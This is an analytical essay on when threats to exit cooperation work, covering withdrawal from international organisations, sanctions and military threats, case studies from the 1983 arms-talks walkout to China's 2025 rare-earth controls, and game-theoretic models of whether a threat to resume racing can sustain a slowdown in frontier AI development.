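Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* that joining an organisation is a way for a government to restrict its own future choices. A government that leaves may therefore look unreliable even to countries with no interest in the dispute. In their data, firms that rate political risk were more likely to downgrade a country after it left an organisation. Other governments were less likely to sign later treaties with it, and it was less likely to win a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expected the direct economic losses to be more limited.

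Some of these penalties may not be due to the withdrawal. A government that is turning away from its partners may leave an organisation, sign fewer treaties and alarm investors at the same time. Controlling for a country's earlier conduct can reduce this problem, but cannot remove it if the government changed direction only recently.

If the penalties are real, they make leaving less attractive, so the other members have more reason to doubt that a country will go. They also make a formal notice of withdrawal more informative, because a country that gives notice risks those penalties. Most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year after a notice. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise the remaining members not to treat the departure as settled during that time. They also note that others soon stop believing a country that repeatedly threatens to leave but stays.

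About half of the countries that withdrew from an international organisation later rejoined it, because the organisation had changed, their own government had changed, or they had overestimated how much other members would concede to keep them.

### When organisations come out stronger

In a series of exploratory case studies, Panke and colleagues found that regional organisations often respond to exit threats and departures by strengthening themselves. The amount of pressure a threat created influenced whether the organisation changed. The direction of change also depended on how power and preferences were distributed among the members, and on whether outside events opened an opportunity for reform. Such an opportunity can arise even when the threatener has no better outside option. An economic crisis, for instance, might make every member more willing to change the rules.

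An organisation can grow stronger after an exit threat without meeting the threatener's demand. If a country threatens to leave because the organisation has too much power, and the other members respond by giving the organisation more, the threat has hardened them. Support for integration rose in other member states during Britain's long departure from the European Union, partly because people there could see how difficult leaving was. A count of institutional changes after exit threats would therefore include both concessions and changes that went against the threatener's demands.

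Giving members more influence may make threats less frequent. *Exit Threats in Regional International Organizations* (2025), a book by the same three researchers, analyses 123 threats between 1945 and 2022 and argues that countries threaten to leave more often when they have few ways to influence decisions. Satisfaction with particular policies and a general attachment to the organisation both make a threat less likely. Organisations that handle complaints well will therefore have few recorded threats to study, which is another source of selection bias.

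### Do organisations survive a departure?

The remaining members will concede more if they think the organisation would collapse without the threatener. To see how often organisations collapse after a member leaves, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. They counted an organisation as dead if it stopped operating, but not if another body replaced or absorbed it. Only 13 percent of withdrawals were from organisations that later died, even counting deaths many years later, and only 7 percent of deaths followed a withdrawal.

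They then estimated how an organisation's risk of death changed in the year after a country announced that it was leaving, allowing for the organisation's size, region and purpose and for the two world wars. For withdrawals in general, they found no statistically significant effect and concluded that the average departure does not raise the risk. But the estimate is very imprecise, because withdrawals and the deaths of organisations are both rare and seldom occur together. The margin of error runs from a risk about 60 percent lower than normal to one about six times as high. The data rule out a general pattern of collapse, but not a moderate increase in risk.

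When a founding member left, the estimated risk of the organisation ending was about five times as high, with a range from about 1.4 to 20 times. In some of these cases the departure was probably a symptom, since members' disappointment with an organisation that no longer works can lead to both the departure and the organisation's end. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982 by not signing a new agreement, when demand for tin had already fallen sharply. The council could not keep prices up, and it ended in 1990.

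Organisations appeared much less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. The estimated risk is almost zero, which usually means that the data contain no deaths in that group. That would not be surprising, because about 0.7 percent of organisations died in a typical year and the data contain 100 withdrawals by powerful countries. Even if these withdrawals had no protective effect, we would expect fewer than one death in the following year.

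Five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member (about 10 percent) eventually ceased to exist, compared with 26 percent of all organisations. But an organisation has to survive for some time before a powerful member can leave it, and large ones tend to last longer anyway. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that organisations were more likely to survive when the departing country later returned. That finding is partly circular, because a country cannot rejoin an organisation that no longer exists.

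An organisation can survive the loss of a major member. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996, so it cut staff and reorganised. The United States did not return, but Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. The organisation survived even after Britain left in 2012 and eight more countries announced their departure over the next five years. The International Bauxite Association, which tried to coordinate countries that mined bauxite, the ore of aluminium, had less room to adapt. It collapsed after losing Australia, which produced 30 percent of the world's supply.

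A member that threatens to leave has the most leverage when the organisation's work depends on what that member contributes. Other members can often replace at least some of the lost money, but a producers' group cannot replace its largest producer. Each member of the small environmental treaties in Barrett's model is also irreplaceable.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the United States announced that it would leave the World Health Organization, and later that year it gave notice to UNESCO. In January 2026 President Trump announced withdrawal from another 66 international bodies, most of them programmes, forums and coalitions. Good Authority counts only six formal organisations among the 66, which would still be a record, because the United States had never left more than two in one year. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the list includes bodies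 that the United States cannot leave because they have no member states, such as the United Nations University.

The president ordered officials to leave the 66 organisations, describing them as contrary to American interests. He set no terms on which the United States would stay, so the announcement is little evidence of whether exit threats work. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see it partly as an appeal to voters who want the government to act against waste and progressive causes. They also point out that the administration could still reverse some of the withdrawals during the waiting periods, perhaps after negotiations.

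The complaints against the World Health Organization were a little more specific. The administration objected to the size of American payments compared with China's, which members could have adjusted, and to the organisation's handling of the Covid-19 pandemic, which they could not undo. Other members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that they might not have reached it with the United States taking part, although the agreement covers fewer countries as a result and the organisation has lost a great deal of money and expertise.

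The United States has stayed in the organisations where it has most influence, including the United Nations, NATO and the World Bank. It can put pressure on these by withholding money. IDDRI, a French policy institute, estimates that the withdrawals announced up to January 2026 account for only 4 percent of what the United States paid to international organisations in 2023. It expects that this spending could fall in 2026 to a quarter of its 2024 level. In December 2025 Vabulas told Khan that the United States owed the United Nations $1.5 billion. The United States keeps its vote and veto while it withholds money, and it can resume payment in stages as it gets what it wants.

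After so many departures, few governments will doubt that the United States is willing to leave an organisation. They have more reason to doubt that a concession would keep it in. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, when the Biden administration recognised improvements in its management and finances and did not want to leave China unopposed there. Two years later a new administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026. An organisation considering a costly reform to satisfy the United States now has to ask whether the next president will honour the bargain, so *q* rises along with *p*.

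## What happened when states threatened rivals and allies with the end of cooperation?

Governments threaten to cut trade or aid far more often than they threaten to leave an international organisation, so researchers have many more cases to study. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset of 1,412 cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed economic sanctions to make another state change its policies. In 567 cases, states only threatened sanctions. In the other 845, they imposed them, sometimes without a threat beforehand.

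The success rate depends on the definition:

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, partly or fully | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gives in, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56.3% |
| The threatener achieves more of its goals than the target does | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

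The second definition is generous, because in a settlement the threatener usually gives something up too. Of those 576 successes, 262 came before any sanctions took effect and 314 came afterwards. If unknown outcomes count as failures, the success rate was 46 percent for disputes that ended at the threat stage and 37 percent for those that went on to sanctions.

Drezner found a wider gap in his 195 American disputes, counting a concession as significant only if the target carried it out:

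| Subject of the dispute | Significant concessions after a threat alone | Significant concessions after sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental protection | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All three | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The difference in trade disputes could be due to chance, but the other two differences are too large for that. Many of the targets that conceded after the United States imposed environmental sanctions did so within days, apparently because they had thought the threat was a bluff. That is, they had underestimated *p* in the rule (*p* − *q*) × *h* > *c* + *r*.

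The figures fit Drezner's explanation that targets willing to concede do so before sanctions begin, but they don't prove it. The bargaining models behind his explanation have done poorly in later tests on the TIES data, particularly in predicting what happens once sanctions begin.

A government deciding whether to make a threat also needs to know what share of all threats succeed without being carried out, because it can't know in advance whether it will have to follow through. If the United States threatened first in all 195 of Drezner's disputes, the threat alone won a significant concession in 90 of them, or 46 percent. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) used an earlier version of TIES with 664 threats made between 1971 and 2000. Governments carried out 332 of these, or half. Bapat and colleagues count every threat carried out as a failure,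 so by that definition at most half could have succeeded.

Most sanctions threats between governments are threats to withdraw cooperation. In 71 of the TIES cases from 2000 to 2005, for instance, the United States pressed members of the International Criminal Court to sign treaties exempting Americans from prosecution. Other sanctions, such as blockades and asset freezes, go further. The data include some threats that were barely serious. A case can begin when an official names the offending conduct and says sanctions are possible, and it ends if nobody mentions them again for a year. Counting such threats probably makes determined ones look less effective than they are.

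### What makes a sanctions threat work?

Studies of sanctions often disagree because each controls for different factors. Bapat and colleagues took 18 factors from earlier research and ran a statistical analysis with each of the 262,143 possible combinations. Whichever other factors were included, threats succeeded more often when the sanctions would impose severe costs on the target and when the threatener acted through an international institution.

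The rule predicts that costs to the target (*h*) should matter, and *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) found that threats work much better as the expected cost to the target rises. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* applies this idea to foreign aid and proposes that a government is better placed to threaten a country it already gives aid to.

Offering the target something in return also seemed to help at the threat stage, while bundling several demands together seemed to hurt, though both results depended on which other factors were in the analysis. An offer makes complying more attractive, and extra demands usually make it less so. The sanctions' expected cost to the threatener had no consistent effect. This is surprising because a threat that is expensive to carry out should be harder to believe. Governments may avoid making expensive threats unless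 they are determined to carry them out, which would hide the effect.

### Threats of military force

Threats of force are a useful comparison because researchers have defined them more strictly. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which a state explicitly demanded a material change and threatened force if the target refused. The targets complied fully in 87 of them (41.4 percent). A threat counts as a failure if the state that made it had to take what it wanted by force.

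This rate is close to the 37.5 percent for sanctions under the strictest definition, but the two aren't directly comparable. Sechser requires the target to meet the main substance of the demand and leaves out vague threats, whereas TIES counts partial concessions as successes and includes vague threats. An attack may also do the target far more harm than withdrawing cooperation would.

States that spent more on their armed forces than the states they threatened succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those that spent less. These figures don't show that weakness helps, because weak states probably threaten stronger ones only when they have a special reason to expect success. Threats accompanied by troop movements or other military displays succeeded in 50 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for threats without them. Democracies did no better than other states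 (40 percent against 42 percent), although the theory of audience costs implies that they should.

None of these datasets shows what the target expected the threatener to do once the target complied. The five cases below give better evidence on that part of the decision.

### The Soviet walkout of 1983

In December 1979, NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union was already deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach any Western European capital. Soviet leaders warned that they would stop negotiating if the American missiles arrived. On 23 November 1983, the day after West Germany's parliament approved the deployment, the Soviet delegation left the talks in Geneva. Soviet leaders said they would return only if NATO removed the missiles.

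NATO had little to lose from this exit except public support, which mattered because millions of Western Europeans had protested against the missiles. The Soviet Union lost its main forum for limiting the Pershing II, an American missile that could hit Soviet territory within minutes of launch. The Soviets had offered to cut their SS-20s in Europe to roughly the number of British and French missiles, but only if the United States deployed none. If NATO had accepted, it would have had no American missiles to match the remaining SS-20s, and its governments would have backed down in public. In the rule, *h* was small, while *c* and *r* were large.

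NATO went ahead with the deployment. The Soviet Union let its talks on long-range weapons lapse too, and announced new missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Its clearest gain came in June 1984, when the Dutch government postponed its decision on deployment. In November 1984, shortly after President Reagan's re-election, the Soviet Union agreed to discuss new negotiations. The negotiations began in March 1985 with the American missiles still in place.

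The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 did remove those missiles, but it required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 of its own, compared with 846 for the United States. Some historians credit NATO's firmness for this result. Others, including the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen, give more weight to changes in Soviet thinking under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985. Under either explanation, the walkout achieved very little. Such a result would not count as compliance in Sechser's data, where the target must have acted because of the threat.

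### North Korea's notice of withdrawal

Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In 1992, inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and they later asked to visit two suspected waste sites. On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal. It objected to the inspections and to a large American and South Korean military exercise.

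No country had ever left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend it permanently. North Korea's withdrawal would therefore have hurt the United States well beyond the Korean peninsula. North Korea gained little from membership, but leaving would have exposed it to sanctions and perhaps to an attack on its reactors. The notice period made the threat more believable and gave the United States a deadline.

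American officials agreed to talks, a small concession. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States gave assurances against the threat or use of force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal. But the dispute over inspections continued. In 1994, North Korea removed fuel from its reactor, destroying evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The United States sought sanctions and considered military action. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter then reopened negotiations.

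In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and the plant that separated plutonium. In return, the United States promised to arrange the supply of two new reactors that were harder to use for weapons, along with 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Neither side trusted the other to keep a promise for long, so they exchanged benefits in stages. North Korea had to satisfy the inspectors about its past activities before receiving the key nuclear parts for the new reactors. Each side could stop if the other did, which limited what it would lose if the other broke a promise.

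The freeze lasted about eight years. Construction of the reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on another route to a bomb, using enriched uranium. The fuel deliveries stopped, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Leon Sigal, in *Disarming Strangers* (1998), argues that American pressure repeatedly failed and that progress came when the United States offered cooperation. Some American officials gave more credit to the threat of sanctions and military preparations. A third view is that North Korea always intended to build a bomb and used the talks to gain time. North Korea's notice of withdrawal clearly helped it get direct talks, but these explanations differ on whether it wanted the later bargain or just the delay.

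### The ultimatum over the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it by testing a new cruise missile. On 4 December 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to full and verifiable compliance.

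Russia had good reason to believe the American threat to leave the treaty, but little reason to believe that complying would prevent it. President Trump had announced in October that the United States would leave, and American officials also complained that the treaty did not restrict China, which Russia could do nothing about. Suppose Russia put the chance of an American departure at 95 percent if it refused and 85 percent if it complied, and would lose 50 from the departure. Complying would then have reduced its expected loss by only 5, which is the left side of the rule. To comply, Russia would have had to destroy missiles it had already deployed and, in effect, admit that it had lied about them for years.

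The American exit would also have benefited Russia, which could then build such missiles openly. Russia mainly worried that the United States might station new missiles in Europe, but the Americans had none ready and no ally had offered to host them. In January 2019, Russia displayed what it said was the disputed missile and claimed a range of 480 kilometres. American officials replied that a display could not prove how far the missile would fly.

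The United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 2 February 2019 and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations the same day. Less than three weeks after the treaty ended in August 2019, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. Russia proposed that neither side deploy such missiles in Europe, but NATO rejected the proposal because it believed Russia had already deployed them. In August 2025, Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by its promise not to deploy them first.

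Analysts disagree about which government wanted to be rid of the treaty. Russian officials had complained since the 2000s that it denied them missiles that their neighbours were acquiring, and some Americans wanted the same kind of missiles to counter China. The ultimatum may have been meant mainly for America's allies, some of which had asked for more time. On the day Pompeo announced it, NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared that Russia had violated the treaty. If the aim was to get Europeans to blame Russia for the treaty's collapse, the ultimatum was fairly successful, though it did not change Russia's conduct.

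### West Germany and the American guarantee

West Germany was on the front line of the Cold War and depended on American troops for its defence. In 1954 it promised not to produce nuclear weapons on its territory, but its leaders later looked for ways around the promise, including a joint project with France and Italy. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that American protection alone was not enough to stop them, and that the United States also had to threaten to abandon West Germany.

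A country in danger has reason to want both an ally's protection and its own nuclear weapons, because it can never be sure that the protection will last. Reviewing Gerzhoy's work in *Article Review 50*, Miller (2016) notes that 12 of the 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy argues that the protector should threaten to leave if its ally builds these weapons, and promise to maintain or strengthen its commitment if the ally gives up the attempt. He expects this to work only if the ally depends heavily on that protection.

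The pressure was especially clear in 1963. In January, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with France, whose president wanted a Europe less dependent on the United States. The Kennedy administration let the West Germans know that they could not count on American protection if they joined that effort. In May, the West German parliament added a preamble to the treaty affirming the country's ties to the United States and NATO. In August, West Germany signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

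If the Americans had left, West Germany would have faced the Soviet army without its main protector, so *h* was enormous. Leaving would also have put the American position in Europe at risk, but the threat was plausible because American leaders wanted to bring troops home. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) explains why they found this difficult. They could leave safely only if the Europeans were strong enough to balance Soviet power by themselves, but a West German military build-up might have provoked the Soviet Union to attack before the build-up was complete. European allies that understood this danger obstructed American efforts to replace American troops with European forces.

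The assurance was less secure than the size of the American force suggests. The United States had proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet with nuclear missiles that several NATO members would operate together. After President Johnson dropped the plan, West German leaders again showed interest in nuclear weapons. Miller takes this as a sign that a share in nuclear decisions had been an important part of the assurance, and asks how many troops and how much consultation would have been enough without that share. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

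Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, gives American coercion a smaller role. He argues that preventing an ally from starting a nuclear programme is easier than stopping one already under way, and that conventional forces stationed nearby do much to make a guarantee believable. When allies gave up their nuclear efforts, he thinks their economic and technological reliance on the United States mattered more than threats to abandon them. The danger of a Soviet attack gave West Germany another reason for restraint. These explanations overlap, and all of them depend on West Germany having a lot to lose, so the case is good evidence that dependence matters but weaker evidence that the threat of abandonment was necessary.

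### China's rare-earth controls

Manufacturers use rare earths, a group of 17 metals, in the powerful magnets found in cars, wind turbines and guided missiles. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. On 9 October 2025, it announced controls that would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for some goods made outside China that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The broadest rules were due to take effect on 1 December.

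Chinese officials presented the controls as a legitimate security measure. They made no formal list of demands but complained about recent American actions. The most important of these was a 29 September rule that extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. President Trump responded to the controls by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November.

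Carrying out the threat would have cost China little in lost sales. The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals from all countries in 2024, but far more valuable products depend on them. Earlier in 2025, Ford had stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it could not get enough magnets. In the longer term, China risked losing customers, and the US tariff would have put a much larger part of its trade at risk.

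On 30 October, three weeks after the announcement, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October controls for a year and promised to buy American soybeans. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over the drug fentanyl. Neither side had to trust the other much, because each could restore its measures if the other broke the deal. The one-year limit also made it easier to concede, since neither government gave anything up permanently.

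China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April 2025 for seven other rare earths, so American companies still needed Chinese permission for some essential supplies. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the fentanyl tariff did not authorise tariffs. The ruling removed part of what the United States had bargained with. Under the terms agreed in Busan, the suspension of China's October controls would run until 10 November 2026 unless the two governments extended it.

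Some observers think China designed the controls as a bargaining chip to undo the ownership rule. Others think it wanted a permanent system like the American one, because the regulations were so detailed. China was willing to suspend the controls within weeks, which supports the first explanation. But it kept the option of restoring them, which also fits the second.

The United States had already started trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. In July 2025, the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and to guarantee it a minimum price. In October, the United States and Australia agreed to invest in new mines and refineries. Japan's experience suggests this will be slow. After China restricted rare-earth supplies to Japan in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to reduce China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90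 percent to about 60 percent.

### Dependent allies and rivals

The five targets differed both in how much they needed the threatener and in how far they could expect it to stay:

| Target | What it would lose | Reason to expect cooperation if it complied | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 1983 | Arms talks and some public support | The talks would go on, with no American missiles in place | Deployed the missiles |
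| United States, 1993 | Confidence in a major treaty | Weak at first, then a staged exchange | Negotiated |
| Russia, 2018 | Limits on American missiles | Almost none | Refused and suspended the treaty too |
| West Germany, 1960s | Its main military protection | American troops and a shared enemy | Complied, with delays |
| United States, 2025 | Supplies for important industries | Suspensions that each side could reverse | Traded concessions |

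Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, suggests why allies and rivals might respond differently to economic pressure. States that expect many future conflicts with each other are more willing to use it, but a target that gives in to a rival may be weaker in their next dispute. Conceding to an ally carries less of this risk. States may therefore use economic pressure most often against the targets least willing to yield to it.

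Suppose an ally would lose 100 if its protector left. The ally thinks this is 40 percent likely if it refuses and 5 percent likely if it complies, so the left side of the rule is 35. Now suppose a rival would lose 40 if the threatener ended cooperation. The rival is 90 percent sure this will happen if it refuses, but thinks it is 70 percent likely even if it complies, so the left side is only 8. The rival finds the threat more believable than the ally does, but has much less reason to comply.

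The statistics don't show this difference clearly. Some studies have found that sanctions work better against allies, and others that they work worse. Bapat and colleagues found no systematic effect of either formal alliances or long-standing rivalries. This may be because both labels are poor measures of dependence. France was an American ally too, but it built its own bomb and left NATO's military command in 1966. The United States was China's rival in 2025, but it could not quickly replace Chinese rare earths.

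Rivals reached agreements in 1987, 1994 and 2025. Each was an exchange in which both sides gave something up, with inspections, stages or an expiry date to limit the damage if the other cheated. The demands that a rival give way first, in 1983 and 2018, failed. This pattern could be a coincidence, since the cases are few and were chosen because they are well known, but it fits the rule, because an exchange lowers both *c* and *r*.

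An ally's dependence can also undermine a threat meant to stop it from seeking nuclear weapons. West German leaders wanted nuclear weapons partly because they feared the Americans would leave, so a threat to leave gave them another reason to want them. Miller also asks why allies start nuclear programmes if they can foresee the pressure. He suggests that West Germany may not have expected it, because the United States did not gain a reputation for punishing such programmes until the 1970s.

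## Would the threat to resume racing hold an AI slowdown together?

Suppose two AI companies, or two governments, agree to develop frontier AI more slowly than they could, which supporters call pacing. Each will worry that the other is secretly advancing faster than agreed. One possible safeguard is an exit threat, where each side warns that it will end its own restraint if the other cheats. A threat to sabotage a rival's data centres goes further, because sabotage is an attack.

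The principle is the same as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a partner who cheats today loses the gains from cooperating later. With AI, though, a developer could train models in secret and build a lead before anyone notices. Resuming the race would also expose both sides, including the threatener, to the danger that persuaded them to slow down. In the rule (*p* − *q*) × *h* > *c* + *r*, *p* is therefore the chance that the threatener discovers the cheating in time and then chooses to race.

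### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research and institutions raise a safety threshold at a steady speed. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

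A company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, though less strongly. Suppose the threshold rises at half the companies' top speed. Suppose also that a company racing at full speed adds 2 to the growth rate of its own profits and takes 1 from its rival's. Switching from pacing to racing raises a company's speed by one half. If both switch, each company's profits grow faster by ½ × (2 − 1), or 0.5. A company that switches while its rival's speed stays the same gains ½ × 2, or 1. What the companies do depends on how these gains compare with the rate at which disaster strikes above the threshold:

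| Rate of disaster above the threshold | Which plan can be an equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing | Both would rather pace, but a company whose rival races does better to race too |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | A company that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does |

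The threat to resume racing belongs in the middle row. Each company can pace for as long as the other does, and race forever if the other speeds up. With a disaster rate of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each company per unit of its starting profit, and a race is worth 0.34. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. For the same reason, two companies that expect each other to race will both race, even though each would prefer that both pace.

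Above the upper limit, a company might do better to hold back than to race in response, so its threat to race is no longer credible. Pacing continues anyway, because the danger gives each company its own reason to slow down.

The companies in this version can see each other's progress. Real developers often use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that a company's progress becomes visible only after a fixed delay. A company that speeds up can then build a lead during the delay and keep it once its rival starts racing too. In the middle row, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. The limit in the example is about 0.09 units of time when the disaster rate is 0.6, and 0.61 units when the rate is 0.9. Pacing can survive a longer delay at the higher rate because a lead is worth less if disaster is likely to end it soon. Companies could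 shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators work inside them and report on unreleased models.

Pacing may be less attractive to a leader than this example suggests, because in the model's pacing plan the company behind races until it draws level. A leader far above the safety threshold may prefer to keep racing, since by waiting it would give up growth while the danger continued. The model also assumes that both companies know where the threshold is. If one thought the disaster rate was 0.4 and the other thought it was 0.8, only the second would see any point in pacing. But pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies took into account some of the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, which they ignore in the model.

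### A pause between two states

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a similar threat between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each country's payoff depends on whether it keeps to the pause and whether the other does:

| | The other pauses | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
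| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan supposes that survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control of the technology is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race, so survival with shared control is worth 3 to each. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 90 percent of 3, minus 0.2, which is 2.5. A mutual race is worth 60 percent of 3, minus 0.8, which is 1.0.

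Suppose one country discovers that the other is secretly advancing. The first country's threat to restart is credible because it would get 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. Restarting would recover half the control of the technology, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the 40 percent risk of catastrophe. It would also add 0.6 in development costs and reduce the country's payoff by 0.2 because its survival would be less likely, leaving a net gain of 0.4.

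The would-be cheat must also expect a high enough chance of being caught. Cheating raises its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, so *c* in the rule is 0.7. If the other country finds out in time and restarts, the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, so *h* is 2.2. With *q* and *r* at zero, *p* must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

Deterrence therefore doesn't require near-certain detection, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. Governments would need more monitoring if they found this too risky, or if inspectors sometimes raised false alarms, which Gan rules out. If a country that complied still faced a 10 percent chance of a restart, complying would be worth only 2.35, and the required chance of discovery would rise to 39 percent.

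### Why the agreement runs out of time

Discovering a secret programme helps only if it happens before the follower has overtaken the paused leader. If the programme began at the start of the pause, overtaking would take 12 months. That is longer than the six-month lag because the follower learns partly by copying the leader, and has less to copy as it catches up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later can therefore catch up faster, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

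Inspectors then have to work harder to find it in time. The table measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, they would discover a secret programme that was under way:

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
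| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the monitoring level. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a mutual race, so neither country will accept a level above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that level, inspectors need 6.9 months to have a 32 percent chance of finding a secret programme. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than accept the monitoring needed to deter cheating. The agreement then ends even if nobody has cheated and the threat to resume racing is still believable.

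Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for a secret programme to catch up. Doubling the cost would prevent the agreement from starting. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after a discovery, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. It would last until month 25.5 if both countries also agreed to do the same amount of safety research and could verify it, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

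Rivals of similar strength have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause would last more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example, so it would probably need much cheaper monitoring or limits on computing power.

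### How greater danger can weaken the threat

In the main example, a mutual race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk were *x* instead and everything else stayed the same, restarting would be worth 3 × (1 − *x*) − 0.8. This exceeds the 0.6 from waiting only if *x* is below about 53 percent. Above that level, a country that discovers cheating would rather stay paused than join a race that will probably end in catastrophe. Its rival can foresee this, so monitoring cannot deter the rival from cheating, however good the inspectors are.

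Applying Gan's formulas to other levels of risk shows how suddenly the threat fails:

| Risk of catastrophe in a mutual race | Payoff from restarting (waiting pays 0.6) | Catch-up time needed for an agreement | How long the agreement lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 17.3 months | Cannot start |
| 30% | 1.3 | 10.3 months | Almost 6 months |
| 40% | 1.0 | 6.9 months | 18.9 months |
| 50% | 0.7 | 4.9 months | About 28 months |
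| 60% | 0.4 | No length is enough | Cannot start |

More danger helps the agreement until the danger reaches 53 percent. It makes the pause more valuable, so both countries will pay for more monitoring, and it means a country that cheats loses more if the other resumes racing. Above 53 percent, the countries are playing chicken, a game in which each would rather give way than collide. Both still prefer a mutual pause to a race, but a country that advances can expect the other to tolerate it.

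The rival's decision depends on how dangerous it thinks the government making the threat believes a race would be. A government that wants a rival to join a pause has reason to stress the danger. But if it says that a race would probably end in disaster, the rival may conclude that the government would never resume racing.

Gan also tests the agreement using risks from the scenario behind the model, in which a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe and a completed pause carries a 2.3 percent risk. The leader's threat to restart the race becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research during the pause has made racing less dangerous. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. Something else would have to keep both countries from cheating for the first six months.

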